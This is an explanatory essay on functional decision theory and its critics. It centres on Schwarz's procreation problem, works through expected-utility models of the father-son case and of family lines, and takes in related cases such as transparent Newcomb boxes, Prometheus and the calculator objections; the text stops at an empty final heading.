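# The procreation problem and other counterexamples to functional decision theory

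## How functional decision theory tells an agent to choose

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) to replace the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). FDT tells an agent to treat her choice as the output of a fixed procedure and to pick the output that would be best, given that other people may run or model the same procedure. Critics have described cases in which this looks like terrible advice. In the procreation problem, for instance, FDT tells a man to have a child who will make his life miserable, because his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory.

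All three theories start from expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability and adds up the products. She then chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ over the probabilities because they disagree about how much of the rest of the world the agent should imagine changing when she imagines doing one thing rather than another.

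According to CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. She imagines each act and its effects while holding everything else fixed. According to EDT, she should choose the act that would be the best news, given what she already knows. Every correlation with the act counts, whether or not it is causal. According to FDT, she should choose the output of her decision function that would yield the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. Her decision function, or algorithm, is her rule for choosing, viewed as a mathematical function from situations to choices.

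### Two transparent boxes

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and Gary Drescher later devised a version with transparent boxes. An agent stands before two boxes and can see into both. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. Earlier a predictor, someone who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before she chooses, worked out what this agent would do on seeing two full boxes. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. She put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to leave A behind. Now the agent looks, and both boxes are full. (Dollars stand for utility throughout.)

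A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can empty box B and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also takes both, because she already knows that B is full and the larger sum is the better news. The two theories disagree only if B is opaque. In that case, a follower of CDT still takes both boxes, but a follower of EDT takes B alone, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Under EDT, taking B alone has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

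An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this may seem strange, and they defend it by comparing it to a case of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a ride to the city for $1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. If she will see no point in paying once she is safe, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her there. Many people think it is rational to pay, and the two-box case has the same structure. In both, someone gives a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to those she predicts will give up $1,000 afterwards.

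They add that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 behind if they were told about the transparent boxes in advance. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so.

### What depends on a decision function

FDT bases this advice on a kind of dependence that is broader than causation but narrower than correlation, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, so that both would behave differently if the function's output were different.

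They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both displays depend on the sum, although no signal passes between the calculators and their circuits may differ. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match without any such dependence, since one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model. Causal dependence counts as a special case of this kind of dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what one calculator displays would write something else if the sum came out differently.

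On this picture, a good predictor is like a second calculator. She has a model of the agent, which may be a simulation or just a set of notes, and ideally it gives the same answer as the agent for the same reason that the two calculators' displays agree. A mere statistical correlation has no such basis. In the smoking lesion problem, due to Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99 per cent of the time. Smoking itself is harmless, but smokers tend to get cancer because they tend to have the lesion. The lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, and its effects would be the same if the agent's decision function gave a different output. So a follower of FDT smokes if she enjoys it, as does a follower of CDT. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

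Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the contrast in terms of tokens and types. A token is a single occurrence, and a type is what its occurrences have in common. For example, the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter type "a". A CDT agent intervenes on the token by imagining this one act of hers turning out differently. An FDT agent intervenes on the type by imagining a different output from the function itself, and therefore a different result wherever someone computes or accurately models that function on that input.

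If a function outputs "take only B" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. Supposing that it outputs something else is therefore a counterpossible, a supposition that could not be true. Yudkowsky and Soares name the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning about counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

### The formula, and what it leaves out

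Let V be the utility of the outcome, E the expected value, *a* an act and *x* what the agent has observed. Each theory recommends the *a* that makes the following quantity largest:

- EDT: E( V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a* )
- CDT: E( V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x* )
- FDT: E( V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*) )

The vertical bar means "given", and P stands for the agent's probabilities. The *do* operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value and updates only what lies downstream of that variable in a graph, G. For CDT, the graph shows what causes what. For FDT, it must also show what depends on the output of which function. The agent must already have this graph, because FDT does not yet include a method for constructing it. The expression FDT(P, G, *x*) stands for a variable in the agent's model of the world whose value is the output FDT gives for those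 inputs.

The formulas for EDT and CDT both contain OBS = *x*. An agent using either theory excludes every possibility in which she would have observed something else and calculates expected utility from the rest. The formula for FDT has no such term, so it does not condition on the observation. The observation appears only in the name of the variable, where it specifies which output the agent is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a CDT agent responds to new evidence by conditioning on it, while an FDT agent responds by changing the variable on which she intervenes.

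One line of their paper seems to contradict this. When they apply the formula to the transparent boxes, they include the term OBS = *full*. This must be a slip, because their text and arithmetic have the agent take only B. With the term in place, the agent would consider only cases in which B is full, compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking B alone, and take both.

If the agent's function outputs "take only B" when she sees two full boxes, then with probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this, B is full, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves B empty, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The expected value is $990,010. If the function instead outputs "take both", then with probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this, B is empty, and she gets $1,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, B is full, and she gets $1,001,000.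 The expected value is $11,000. Functional decision theory therefore tells her to take only B, because that output has the higher expected value.

In the second of these calculations, box B is almost always empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. She still believes that it is full and would bet that it contains the million. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an agent's beliefs from the hypothetical scenarios she builds to make a choice, which they compare to notes on scratch paper. A CDT agent considers what she will get from each act, given that B is full. An FDT agent considers what would happen if her procedure responded to two full boxes by taking both. She would then probably never have seen two full boxes, so an outcome she knows is not actual can outweigh the $1,000 in front of her.

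### Acts and policies

The FDT formula selects one act, for the one observation that the agent has made. She could instead select a policy, a plan that assigns a choice to every observation she might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts, the transparent boxes allow four policies. The same payoffs and the same 99 per cent accuracy give these values:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected utility |
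|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities before the agent has observed anything. Here it picks the top row. An FDT agent makes the same two choices one at a time, by asking what to do if it sees a full box and what to do if it sees an empty one.

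UDT is the older theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described an algorithm that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns the output with the best consequences across all the programs that call it, without explicitly updating on the evidence. That version chose an output for each input separately. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall strategy, but he then reported an apparent counterexample in a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes.

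Suppose that two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. The best response to label 1 depends on the response to label 2, so neither copy can determine both responses by considering her own label alone. A policy such as "left for 1, right for 2" specifies both together. McAllister (2011) states the repaired version formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before receiving any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. When an input X arrives, it returns the output that the best mapping assigns to X.

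Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, and that as far as they can tell this matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. So in a problem with one agent and a predictor, an objection to how FDT handles evidence is normally an objection to UDT as well.

### Where the counterexamples came from

The best-known counterexamples come from two pieces published outside academic journals. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. In 2018 he took the unusual step of publishing his criticisms, lightly edited, on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wanted to explain why the theory has struggled to win support among academic philosophers and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.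 The post includes the procreation problem and a case about blackmail. A year later, William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) added the case of an agent who takes a box that she knows contains a bomb. MacAskill had noticed that many people in the online "rationality community" took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and that the academics had said little in public about why.

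Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that FDT is an umbrella term, vague partly by design, and offered UDT as the more concrete theory to argue about. The debate was still going in July 2026, when *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tried to make the same recommendations easier to accept by presenting them as cooperation with one's past self.

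The cases support two complaints that are easily confused. The first is that FDT disregards known facts. An FDT agent facing two full boxes knows exactly how much she would get from each choice, and she takes the smaller sum. Schwarz holds that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. He admits, though, that neither side can prove its judgement about the blackmail case from neutral premises.

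The other complaint is that FDT takes into account the choices of other people who run the same procedure. As Schwarz reads the theory, the agent supposes that FDT recommends a certain act, not just that she herself is disposed to choose it. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, every FDT agent in history would take both.

Either complaint can arise without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of FDT cooperates because she expects her twin to reason as she does. She counts another person's choice, but she has observed nothing about it, so she ignores no known fact. With the transparent boxes, she ignores the contents she can see but counts no one else's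 choice, provided that the predictor has studied only her.

A theory could also avoid one complaint and still face the other. If it conditioned on observations but still had the agent imagine a different output of the shared function, she would cooperate with her twin and take both transparent boxes. Schwarz wonders why the agent does not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". An agent who supposed this without conditioning on what she saw could ignore other people's choices, but would still leave $1,000 in an open box. Both complaints apply to the procreation problem, because the man considers what his father would have done even though he already knows that he exists.

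## The procreation problem

A man deciding whether to have a child knows for certain that doing so would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist. He highly values even a miserable existence, so it would be better for him if FDT recommended having a child. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have one.

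The man in the case only has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case was impossible, because the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the way the son's does, so an FDT father would have declined to procreate. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to think his father faced the same choice, not that the father did. People can have good evidence for something false, and they still have to choose. The reply leaves open how good this evidence could remain once the son also thinks about his grandfather and earlier ancestors.

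The strength of the man's wish to exist also matters. If he did not care whether he had ever lived, the possibility of his father declining to have children would give him no reason to accept a miserable life.

### When FDT recommends having the child

Schwarz gives no numbers, but the case is easy to quantify. Let the value to the man be 0 for never existing, *m* for a miserable life with a child, and *g* for a good life without one. Let *p* be the probability that his father faced the same choice and ran FDT. Assume that otherwise the father would have had a child whatever FDT recommends.

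A follower of CDT holds the past fixed, since nothing he does now can change the fact that his father had a son. He declines because *g* is larger than *m*, whatever the value of *p*.

EDT gives the same advice as CDT to an agent who already knows that he exists. Even if his choice is evidence about how his father reasoned, that reasoning affects his utility only through whether he exists, which he already knows. So he compares *g* with *m* and declines to procreate. EDT agrees with FDT rather than CDT in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but here, as in the transparent boxes problem, EDT and CDT both disagree with FDT.

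An FDT agent considers each output of the function. If FDT recommends having a child, his father certainly has him, and he gets *m*. If FDT recommends declining, then with probability *p* his father also declines and the man never exists, which is worth 0. With probability 1 − *p* his father has him anyway, and he gets *g*. The expected utility of declining is therefore (1 − *p*)*g*, so FDT recommends having the child whenever *m* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

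Take *g* = 100, *m* = 60 and *p* = 0.5. Having the child is worth 60 and declining is worth 50, so an FDT agent has the child and lives at 60 when he could have lived at 100. The verdict changes if either *m* or *p* falls far enough:

| *m* | *p* | Have the child | Decline | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | having the child |
| 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | declining |
| 60 | 0.3 | 60 | 70 | declining |
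| 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | having the child |
| −10 | 0.95 | −10 | 5 | declining |

FDT's recommendation switches at *m* = 50 when *p* is 0.5, and at *p* = 0.4 when *m* is 60. In the last row, the man would rather never have lived than live miserably, so FDT never recommends having a child, however sure he is about his father.

Equivalently, FDT recommends having the child when the man's resulting loss, *g* − *m*, is less than *pg*. In effect he accepts this loss in return for a probability *p* of having had a life at all, much as the agent in the desert pays $1,000 for her ride to the city. If he thought there was one chance in a thousand that his father had faced the same choice and followed FDT, he would accept a loss of up to 0.1 on this scale.

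So the description alone does not determine what FDT recommends. A life worth 60 hardly sounds "miserable" when a good life is worth 100. A life worth 10 fits the word better, and at that value FDT recommends procreating only if *p* is above 0.9. Schwarz can stipulate strong evidence about the father, so he still has a counterexample. But a reader who imagines a ruined life and a vague suspicion about the father is imagining a case in which FDT recommends against procreating.

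On the other hand, the assumption that the father would otherwise have had a child anyway makes declining look better than it might. Suppose that a father who was not following FDT in the same choice would have had a child only with probability *r*. Having the child is then worth (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)*m*, and declining is worth (1 − *p*)*rg*. With *g* = 100, *m* = 60 and both *p* and *r* at 0.5, the two values are 45 and 25. FDT now recommends the child for any *m* above about 33. (Here *p* has to be the probability before the man counts his own existence as evidence.)

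Schwarz seems to have had a value of *r* below 1 in mind. He notes in passing that FDT's advice slightly confirms the hypothesis that the father used FDT when he faced the same choice, because the son knows that his father did have a child. If *r* were 1, the son would have been equally likely to exist whether or not his father used FDT, so his existence would not confirm the hypothesis. With *p* and *r* both at 0.5, his existence raises the probability of the hypothesis from one half to two thirds.

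Defenders of FDT agree that the theory recommends having the child. One of them, who writes as Heighn, works through the case in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn values life without children at $1,000,000 and life with them at $100,000, and gives an agent who has a child a 0.99 probability of existing. Having the child is then worth $99,000 and declining $10,000. (This is the formula above with *p* at 0.98 and *r* at 0.5.) A follower of CDT takes his existence for granted, declines, and gets $1,000,000. Heighn says the CDT agent makes $990,000 more than the FDT agent, but on these figures the difference is $901,000. Heighn accepts that the FDT agent has the worse life but objects that the problem is set up unfairly.

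### Why it is stranger than blackmail

Schwarz introduces the case just after discussing blackmail, and says it leads to "even stranger results". He thinks an FDT agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer $1 is making a terrible choice, but he concedes that people who know she follows FDT are less likely to blackmail her. He agrees it makes sense to count such effects, at least when they result from the agent's own dispositions. An engineer building an agent to collect the most utility over its lifetime might well take them into account.

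Now suppose the engineer is building the son. The father has already chosen, and he did not base his choice on a prediction about his son, so nothing the engineer puts into the son can have influenced it. With *g* at 100 and *m* at 60, a son who follows CDT will have a life worth 100 and a son who follows FDT will have a life worth 60, whatever theory the father followed. The engineer should therefore build a son who follows CDT.

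FDT gives different advice because, when the son considers not having children, he has to suppose that FDT recommends this choice. If his father also followed FDT, his father would then have made the same choice, and the son would not exist. The son therefore counts his own existence as a benefit of having children, although only someone who had designed both him and his father could have secured that benefit.

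In a January 2019 discussion under the post, a commenter argued that FDT agents do better once one counts how rarely they end up in the bad situations. Schwarz agreed that, on average across a population, purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish followers of CDT. But he thought the right test was which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admitted that he could not prove his test superior. In a postscript, he added that in the procreation case, unlike in blackmail, he could not see even a meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

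The figures support him if the father's theory is held fixed while the son's varies. Among sons whose fathers were alike, those who follow CDT are each 40 better off than those who follow FDT, and none of them owes his existence to his own theory. A comparison between families that each keep to one theory for generations might give a different result, but it would need a link between a father's theory and his son's that the original case does not include.

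### Creators who select for a choice

Seven years before the procreation problem appeared, HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011) described a case in which an agent's existence depends on her choice. It was posted on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion of FDT and UDT has taken place. The agent faces two boxes with $100 in each and may take both or only box B. A trustworthy being then tells her that she was created by a god named Prometheus, who looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those that he guessed would grow into people who take only box B in this very situation. His foresight was very good but not perfect. Her choice will have no consequences apart from the money.

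Prometheus is a predictor, and the agent's existence corresponds to the million she can see in the transparent box. If he predicts by modeling her reasoning, an FDT agent who values her life leaves $100 behind. Because no relative's choice is involved, the case raises the objection that FDT ignores known facts without also raising the objection that it counts other people's choices.

One hundred dollars is a small price for a life, and many readers may not mind the advice. Aris Katsaris, a commenter, proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people who he believes will choose to mutilate themselves horribly when they could have a million dollars instead. Katsaris would take the money. If Prometheus were right 99.99 per cent of the time, about 10,000 people would mutilate themselves for each one who took the million, but Katsaris already knew which kind of person he was.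 HonoreDB thought that real parents could sometimes be in Prometheus's position. They might be justifiably confident that their child would turn out a certain way, and might not have had the child if they had thought otherwise.

HonoreDB then made a much more ambitious argument about evolution by natural selection, calling it Azathoth and treating it as another creator with a preference about what its creatures do. People exist because their ancestors reproduced. If an agent should take one box to please Prometheus, then perhaps she should have as many children as she can to please Azathoth, even by cheating or violence. HonoreDB suggested that she would have to balance a lower chance of having existed against everything else she values, as in the calculation above. HonoreDB did not mean the post as advice and ended it by asking readers to refute the argument.

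One commenter's refutation fits FDT well. Evolution produces the descendants of those who reproduced. It does not predict whether those descendants will reproduce, and it contains no computation that resembles an agent's reasoning, so nothing in it depends on the output of her decision function. Another commenter compared the argument to the smoking lesion problem, where an FDT agent also ignores the correlation. An FDT agent can therefore take one box from Prometheus without treating evolution as a reason to reproduce. But the first commenter allowed that someone might be in a situation like Newcomb's problem with her own parents if they had made a similar decision about whether to have her, which is roughly the procreation problem.

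The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives a more recent case in which the agent's existence is not at stake. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time and wakes only those he thinks would do it. Suppose that never waking is worth 0, waking and keeping both legs 100, and waking but losing one 60. An FDT agent values cutting off the leg at 0.999 × 60, or 59.94, and keeping it at 0.001 × 100, or 0.1, so she cuts it off.

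The essay objects that she is already awake, so cutting off her leg cannot make it any more likely that she woke. It grants that it may be good to be disposed to cut it off, but denies that this makes the act rational when the time comes. Someone who has doubts about assigning a value to never existing can still find this case compelling, because a sleeper who never wakes is a real person who misses something. In the procreation problem, no such person exists in the outcome the man wants to avoid.

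### The value of never existing

When Heighn defended FDT's advice a second time, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a commenter asked how someone who does not exist could have a utility function that values existing. The question reflects a familiar philosophical argument. If existing is better for a man than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for him. But if he had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. On this view, the calculation is wrong to assign 0 to never existing, because a welfare of 0 belongs to someone whose life contains nothing good or bad, and a man who never exists has no welfare at all. One possible reply is that existing can be better for a person who exists, even though never existing would not have been worse for anyone.

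The procreation problem does not depend on who is right about this. Utility here measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and the man whose wants are being measured exists. He can prefer a world history that contains him to one that does not, just as he can care about what happens after his death. A reply to the commenter argued similarly that an agent can have a certain utility function and decision procedure in a hypothetical case, even if some versions of them are incompatible with the agent's existence.

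Not everyone has this preference. HonoreDB distinguished minding that one will cease to exist from minding that one might never have existed, and suspected that most people think the universe is better with them in it. One commenter thought that an impartial agent would not care, because someone else would presumably be alive and happy instead.

FDT's recommendation depends on how strongly the man prefers a miserable life to never existing. Let *n* be the utility of never existing, which need not be 0. If the father would otherwise have had a child anyway, FDT recommends having the child when *m* is greater than *pn* + (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* at 100, *m* at 60 and *p* at 0.5, this holds only if *n* is below 20. If the man is indifferent between living miserably and never existing, *n* is 60. Declining is then worth 80 to him, so he declines.

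If he cannot rank never existing against living, *n* is undefined and FDT makes no recommendation. CDT and EDT still recommend declining, since neither uses *n*. Applying FDT here therefore requires answering a hard question about value, while CDT and EDT require only comparing two lives.

The same commenter asked whether the man would be dooming his descendants to equally miserable lives. They might be glad to exist, but that does not make it a good idea to create them. The original case leaves out the child's interests. A man who cared about them would have to include them in *m*, and FDT would then be less likely to recommend having a child he expected to be miserable.

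### Knowing that one exists

Even if never existing has a utility, the man knows that he exists. If he conditioned on this fact but still imagined FDT giving a different output, he would exist in every remaining possibility, so he would compare 100 with 60 and decline. FDT gives the bad advice only if he ignores the fact that he exists.

Readers disagree about whether FDT requires this. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* treats the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as updating on what the agent learns, unlike UDT. According to a note added later to the post, the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer may not update. If FDT does update, it can recommend that the man decline. But that reading fits badly with the paper's general formula and its advice about the transparent boxes, so the counterexample targets the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

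In the earlier discussion of Prometheus and Azathoth, one commenter supposed that a person has a 95 per cent chance of making the same choice as her parents. The commenter argued that since she exists, she can be certain that they chose to reproduce, so she loses nothing if she is among the 5 per cent who choose differently. Someone replied that the same logic would lead her to take both boxes whenever she could see that they were full. That reply is fair, because a defender of FDT who leaves $1,000 in an open box cannot reject the procreation case merely because the man knows he exists.

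The procreation problem differs from the other cases because nobody can bind himself before he exists. An agent can bind herself before she sees the transparent boxes, and the sleeper could have made a resolution before she fell asleep. A defender can say what the man would have agreed to if he could have been consulted before his conception, but he did not exist then, and it is hard to see why he should now act on that hypothetical agreement.

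Another commenter on HonoreDB's post thought that existence was dangerous to update on because nobody can observe the opposite. An agent can plan for either result of ordinary evidence, but she cannot plan for finding that she does not exist. This makes existence unusual evidence, but it does not give the man a reason to be miserable. He can accept that anyone who can ask whether they exist will find that they do, and still see that he would lose nothing by declining.

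One reply makes the danger real in the Prometheus case. To forecast an agent's choice, Prometheus may have to run a conscious model of her, and the agent cannot be sure that she is not the model. If she is, her choice could help decide whether Prometheus creates the real person. The essay about the sleepers rejects this reply for its own case, because one can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, and because a selfish simulation would care about itself and not about the person it models. The reply does not apply to the procreation problem, because the father ran no model of his son, and the son knows which of them he is.

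Heighn faced the objection when a commenter on a variant of the problem protested, "you already exist!" The commenter thought the agent could be uncertain only about how many branches of a larger multiverse contained him, and that whether to care about this was arguably a matter of preference. An agent who wanted to exist in as many branches as possible would have something to lose by declining. But that wish is unusual, and the man in the original case need only want to be alive.

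In reply, Heighn described the decision procedure as running first in the father, and again in the son only if its output leads the father to have a child. If the son must exist and must choose as his father did, then he is bound to have a child, leaving him little to decide. This argument works only if the match between father and son is certain. If *p* is 0.5, a man can exist and decline to have a child without contradiction, since his father may have followed another theory or faced a different choice. Such a man's life has a value of 100, and the only consideration against his choice is the possibility that he was never born.

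## Which agents share one's algorithm

The man in the procreation problem accepts a miserable life because he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The simplest reply is that his father cannot have done so. Two commenters on Schwarz's post gave different arguments for this reply, one in 2019 and the other in 2022.

### The first ancestor

The 2019 commenter, whom Schwarz addresses as artifax, assumed that the father has a child if and only if the son does. Having a child made the father miserable, so he presumably did it because his own father had followed FDT too, and he preferred a miserable life to none. The grandfather and every man before him would have needed the same reason. But the first man in the family line did not owe his existence to anyone who followed FDT, so he had no reason to accept misery and did not have a child. His descendants, including the man now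 deciding whether to have a child, therefore never existed. Artifax concluded that no FDT agent can ever face the problem.

The 2022 commenter, James, needed only one generation for his argument, because he thought an FDT father whose own existence was not at stake would have declined to procreate. Since this father did procreate, something about his choice must have been different, and James thought any such difference would break the link between the father's choice and his child's.

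Schwarz told both men that he had never meant the match between father and son to be certain. He added that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox. He was willing to be corrected about FDT, but he wanted to see somebody apply the theory properly.

The son must still be able to hold his belief after thinking it through. If he has followed artifax's argument, he knows that some man in his line had a father who did not follow FDT in the same choice. If he can work out that this man was his father, he should expect an FDT father to have declined to have a child, so he no longer has a reason to have one himself. If the man could equally have been his father, his grandfather or himself, he still has a reason. The case therefore depends on what each man knows about his place in the line.

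### A line of possible people

In a small model of this, *N* possible people form a line. The first, the founder, exists whatever anyone decides. Each of the others exists only if the person before him has a child. If the last person has a child, that child is not part of the line. They all follow FDT and have the same evidence, and nobody can tell his own place. As before, a miserable life has value *m*, a good life has value *g*, and never existing has value 0.

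Everyone has the same evidence, so everyone runs the same function on the same input, and its output determines what they all do. If they have children, all *N* people exist and each gets *m*. If they decline, only the founder exists, and he gets *g*. An agent who ignores the fact that he exists gives each place a probability of 1/*N*. For him, having a child is worth *m* and declining is worth *g*/*N*, so he has the child whenever *m* > *g*/*N*. This is the earlier threshold, *m* > (1 − *p*)*g*, with *p* equal to (*N* − 1)/*N*, the probability that he is not the founder.

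With *N* = 3, *g* = 100 and *m* = 60, having a child is worth 60 and declining is worth about 33. All three people have children and have lives worth 60, and no contradiction follows. Each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. That is what happened for two of them but not for the founder, though he has reasoned as well as the others. So Schwarz is right that FDT agents can be in this position.

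James's argument is sound if people know their positions in the line of descent. The problem does not arise for a founder who knows that he is the founder. He exists whatever FDT recommends, so he compares 100 with 60 and declines to procreate, and nobody else comes into existence. Telling the second man that he is second would not restore the problem, because he would be running the function on an input that the founder never had, and his output would not determine the founder's.

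One complication is that FDT has agents set aside what they have observed. If the founder learned his place from an old family record, perhaps he should set that aside too and choose a policy as though he might have been any of the three. The best policy would then be for everyone except the last to have a child. The three lives would be worth 60, 60 and 100, an average of about 73, and the founder would accept misery even though he knew he was the founder. A defender can reply that the founder cares about one particular man, who exists in every possible history. But the defender then needs to explain why agents may rely on knowing who they are but not on knowing what is in a transparent box.

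The model also limits how good the son's evidence can be. Every line has a founder who has the same evidence as everyone else, so that evidence misleads at least one person in each line.

| People in the line | Probability that one's father is in it | With *g* = 100, FDT recommends a child if *m* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5 |

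FDT recommends a life worth 10 only if the family line contains at least eleven generations of people who follow FDT, face the same choice and cannot tell which generation they belong to.

### Who counts in the average

Suppose a second line of three possible people all follow CDT. The founder declines and has a life worth 100, and the other two never exist. The average worth of a life across all three possible people is 60 in the FDT line and about 33 in the CDT line. If only people who exist are counted, the average is still 60 in the FDT line but rises to 100 in the CDT line.

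The average over possible people is one candidate for the statistical sense of doing better that Schwarz could not find. It fits artifax's remark that FDT still comes out ahead in the uncertain version because it makes the agent more likely to exist. But this average counts two people who never exist as having done badly, whereas in the transparent boxes case, the followers of CDT who lower their group's average are real people looking at an empty box. Among everyone alive in the two family lines, each follower of CDT is better off than each follower of FDT.

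Even within the FDT line, no one gains from following FDT himself. Each person benefits because the people before him followed it, and he loses 40 by doing the same.

### Two calculators and the economy

The model stipulates that everyone in the line runs the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that outside such models there may be no fact about whether two physical systems do so. He imagines an ordinary calculator and an otherwise identical foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same abroad as here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result, which is a different function. If the sign marks positive numbers abroad, both calculators add.

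MacAskill thinks there are just two devices, and the function each computes depends on how people read its display. He concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how someone interprets the predictor's workings. FDT would then recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

One commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that relabeling either one's outputs gives the other's. For an agent in Newcomb's problem, a simulation that answers in French is as good as one that answers in English, because what matters to her is which answer goes with which choice and how the predictor responds to it. This seems right, since anyone who has studied both calculators and sees 7336 on one can work out what the other will display without knowing what a minus sign means abroad.

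A harder problem is that too many things might count as running the same algorithm. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects the process's states to the algorithm's steps, and there can be a great many such mappings. MacAskill supposes that part of the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who imagines her algorithm giving a different output must then also imagine a different economy, and her choice between two boxes could depend on that difference.

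In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence, and he counted it among the main obstacles to finding one. He still gave a reason to think that facts about computation exist. Many people hold that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations occur in it, so they need such facts whatever they think of FDT. This argument gives no reason to anyone who rejects that view of the mind. Demski also suggested that agents could treat judgements about computation as subjective, as they already treat the probabilities in a decision problem, though he admitted that more indeterminacy makes matters worse.

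The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated the calculator objection in a 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, and a commenter there pointed to the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a system runs an algorithm. Roughly, Chalmers requires that the system's parts change state in the pattern the algorithm specifies, and that they would also have followed that pattern from other starting states. This excludes many accidental matches, in which a process went through the right states once but would not have followed the pattern from a different start. The commenter thought that, on this account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

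*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, uses a practical test in place of a definition. It treats two processes as equivalent if someone can construct the relabelling and check it over the inputs that matter for the decision. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for processes that plausibly match her own reasoning. For each, she finds the best choice assuming the match is real, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She acts on a match only if the weighted result exceeds CDT's expected utility. Her evidence for a match might be that two machines run the same code, or that she has searched hard for an input on which two systems differ and found none. The US economy is excluded because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could use.

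This is sensible advice for someone dealing with a simulator, but relabelling alone is a weak requirement. If two people each make one yes-or-no choice, some relabelling will always match their answers, because "yes" and "no" can be swapped for one of them. Showing that they share an algorithm therefore requires evidence that the match would hold in other cases, and a father and son who each make this choice once provide very little.

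### Predicting from nationality

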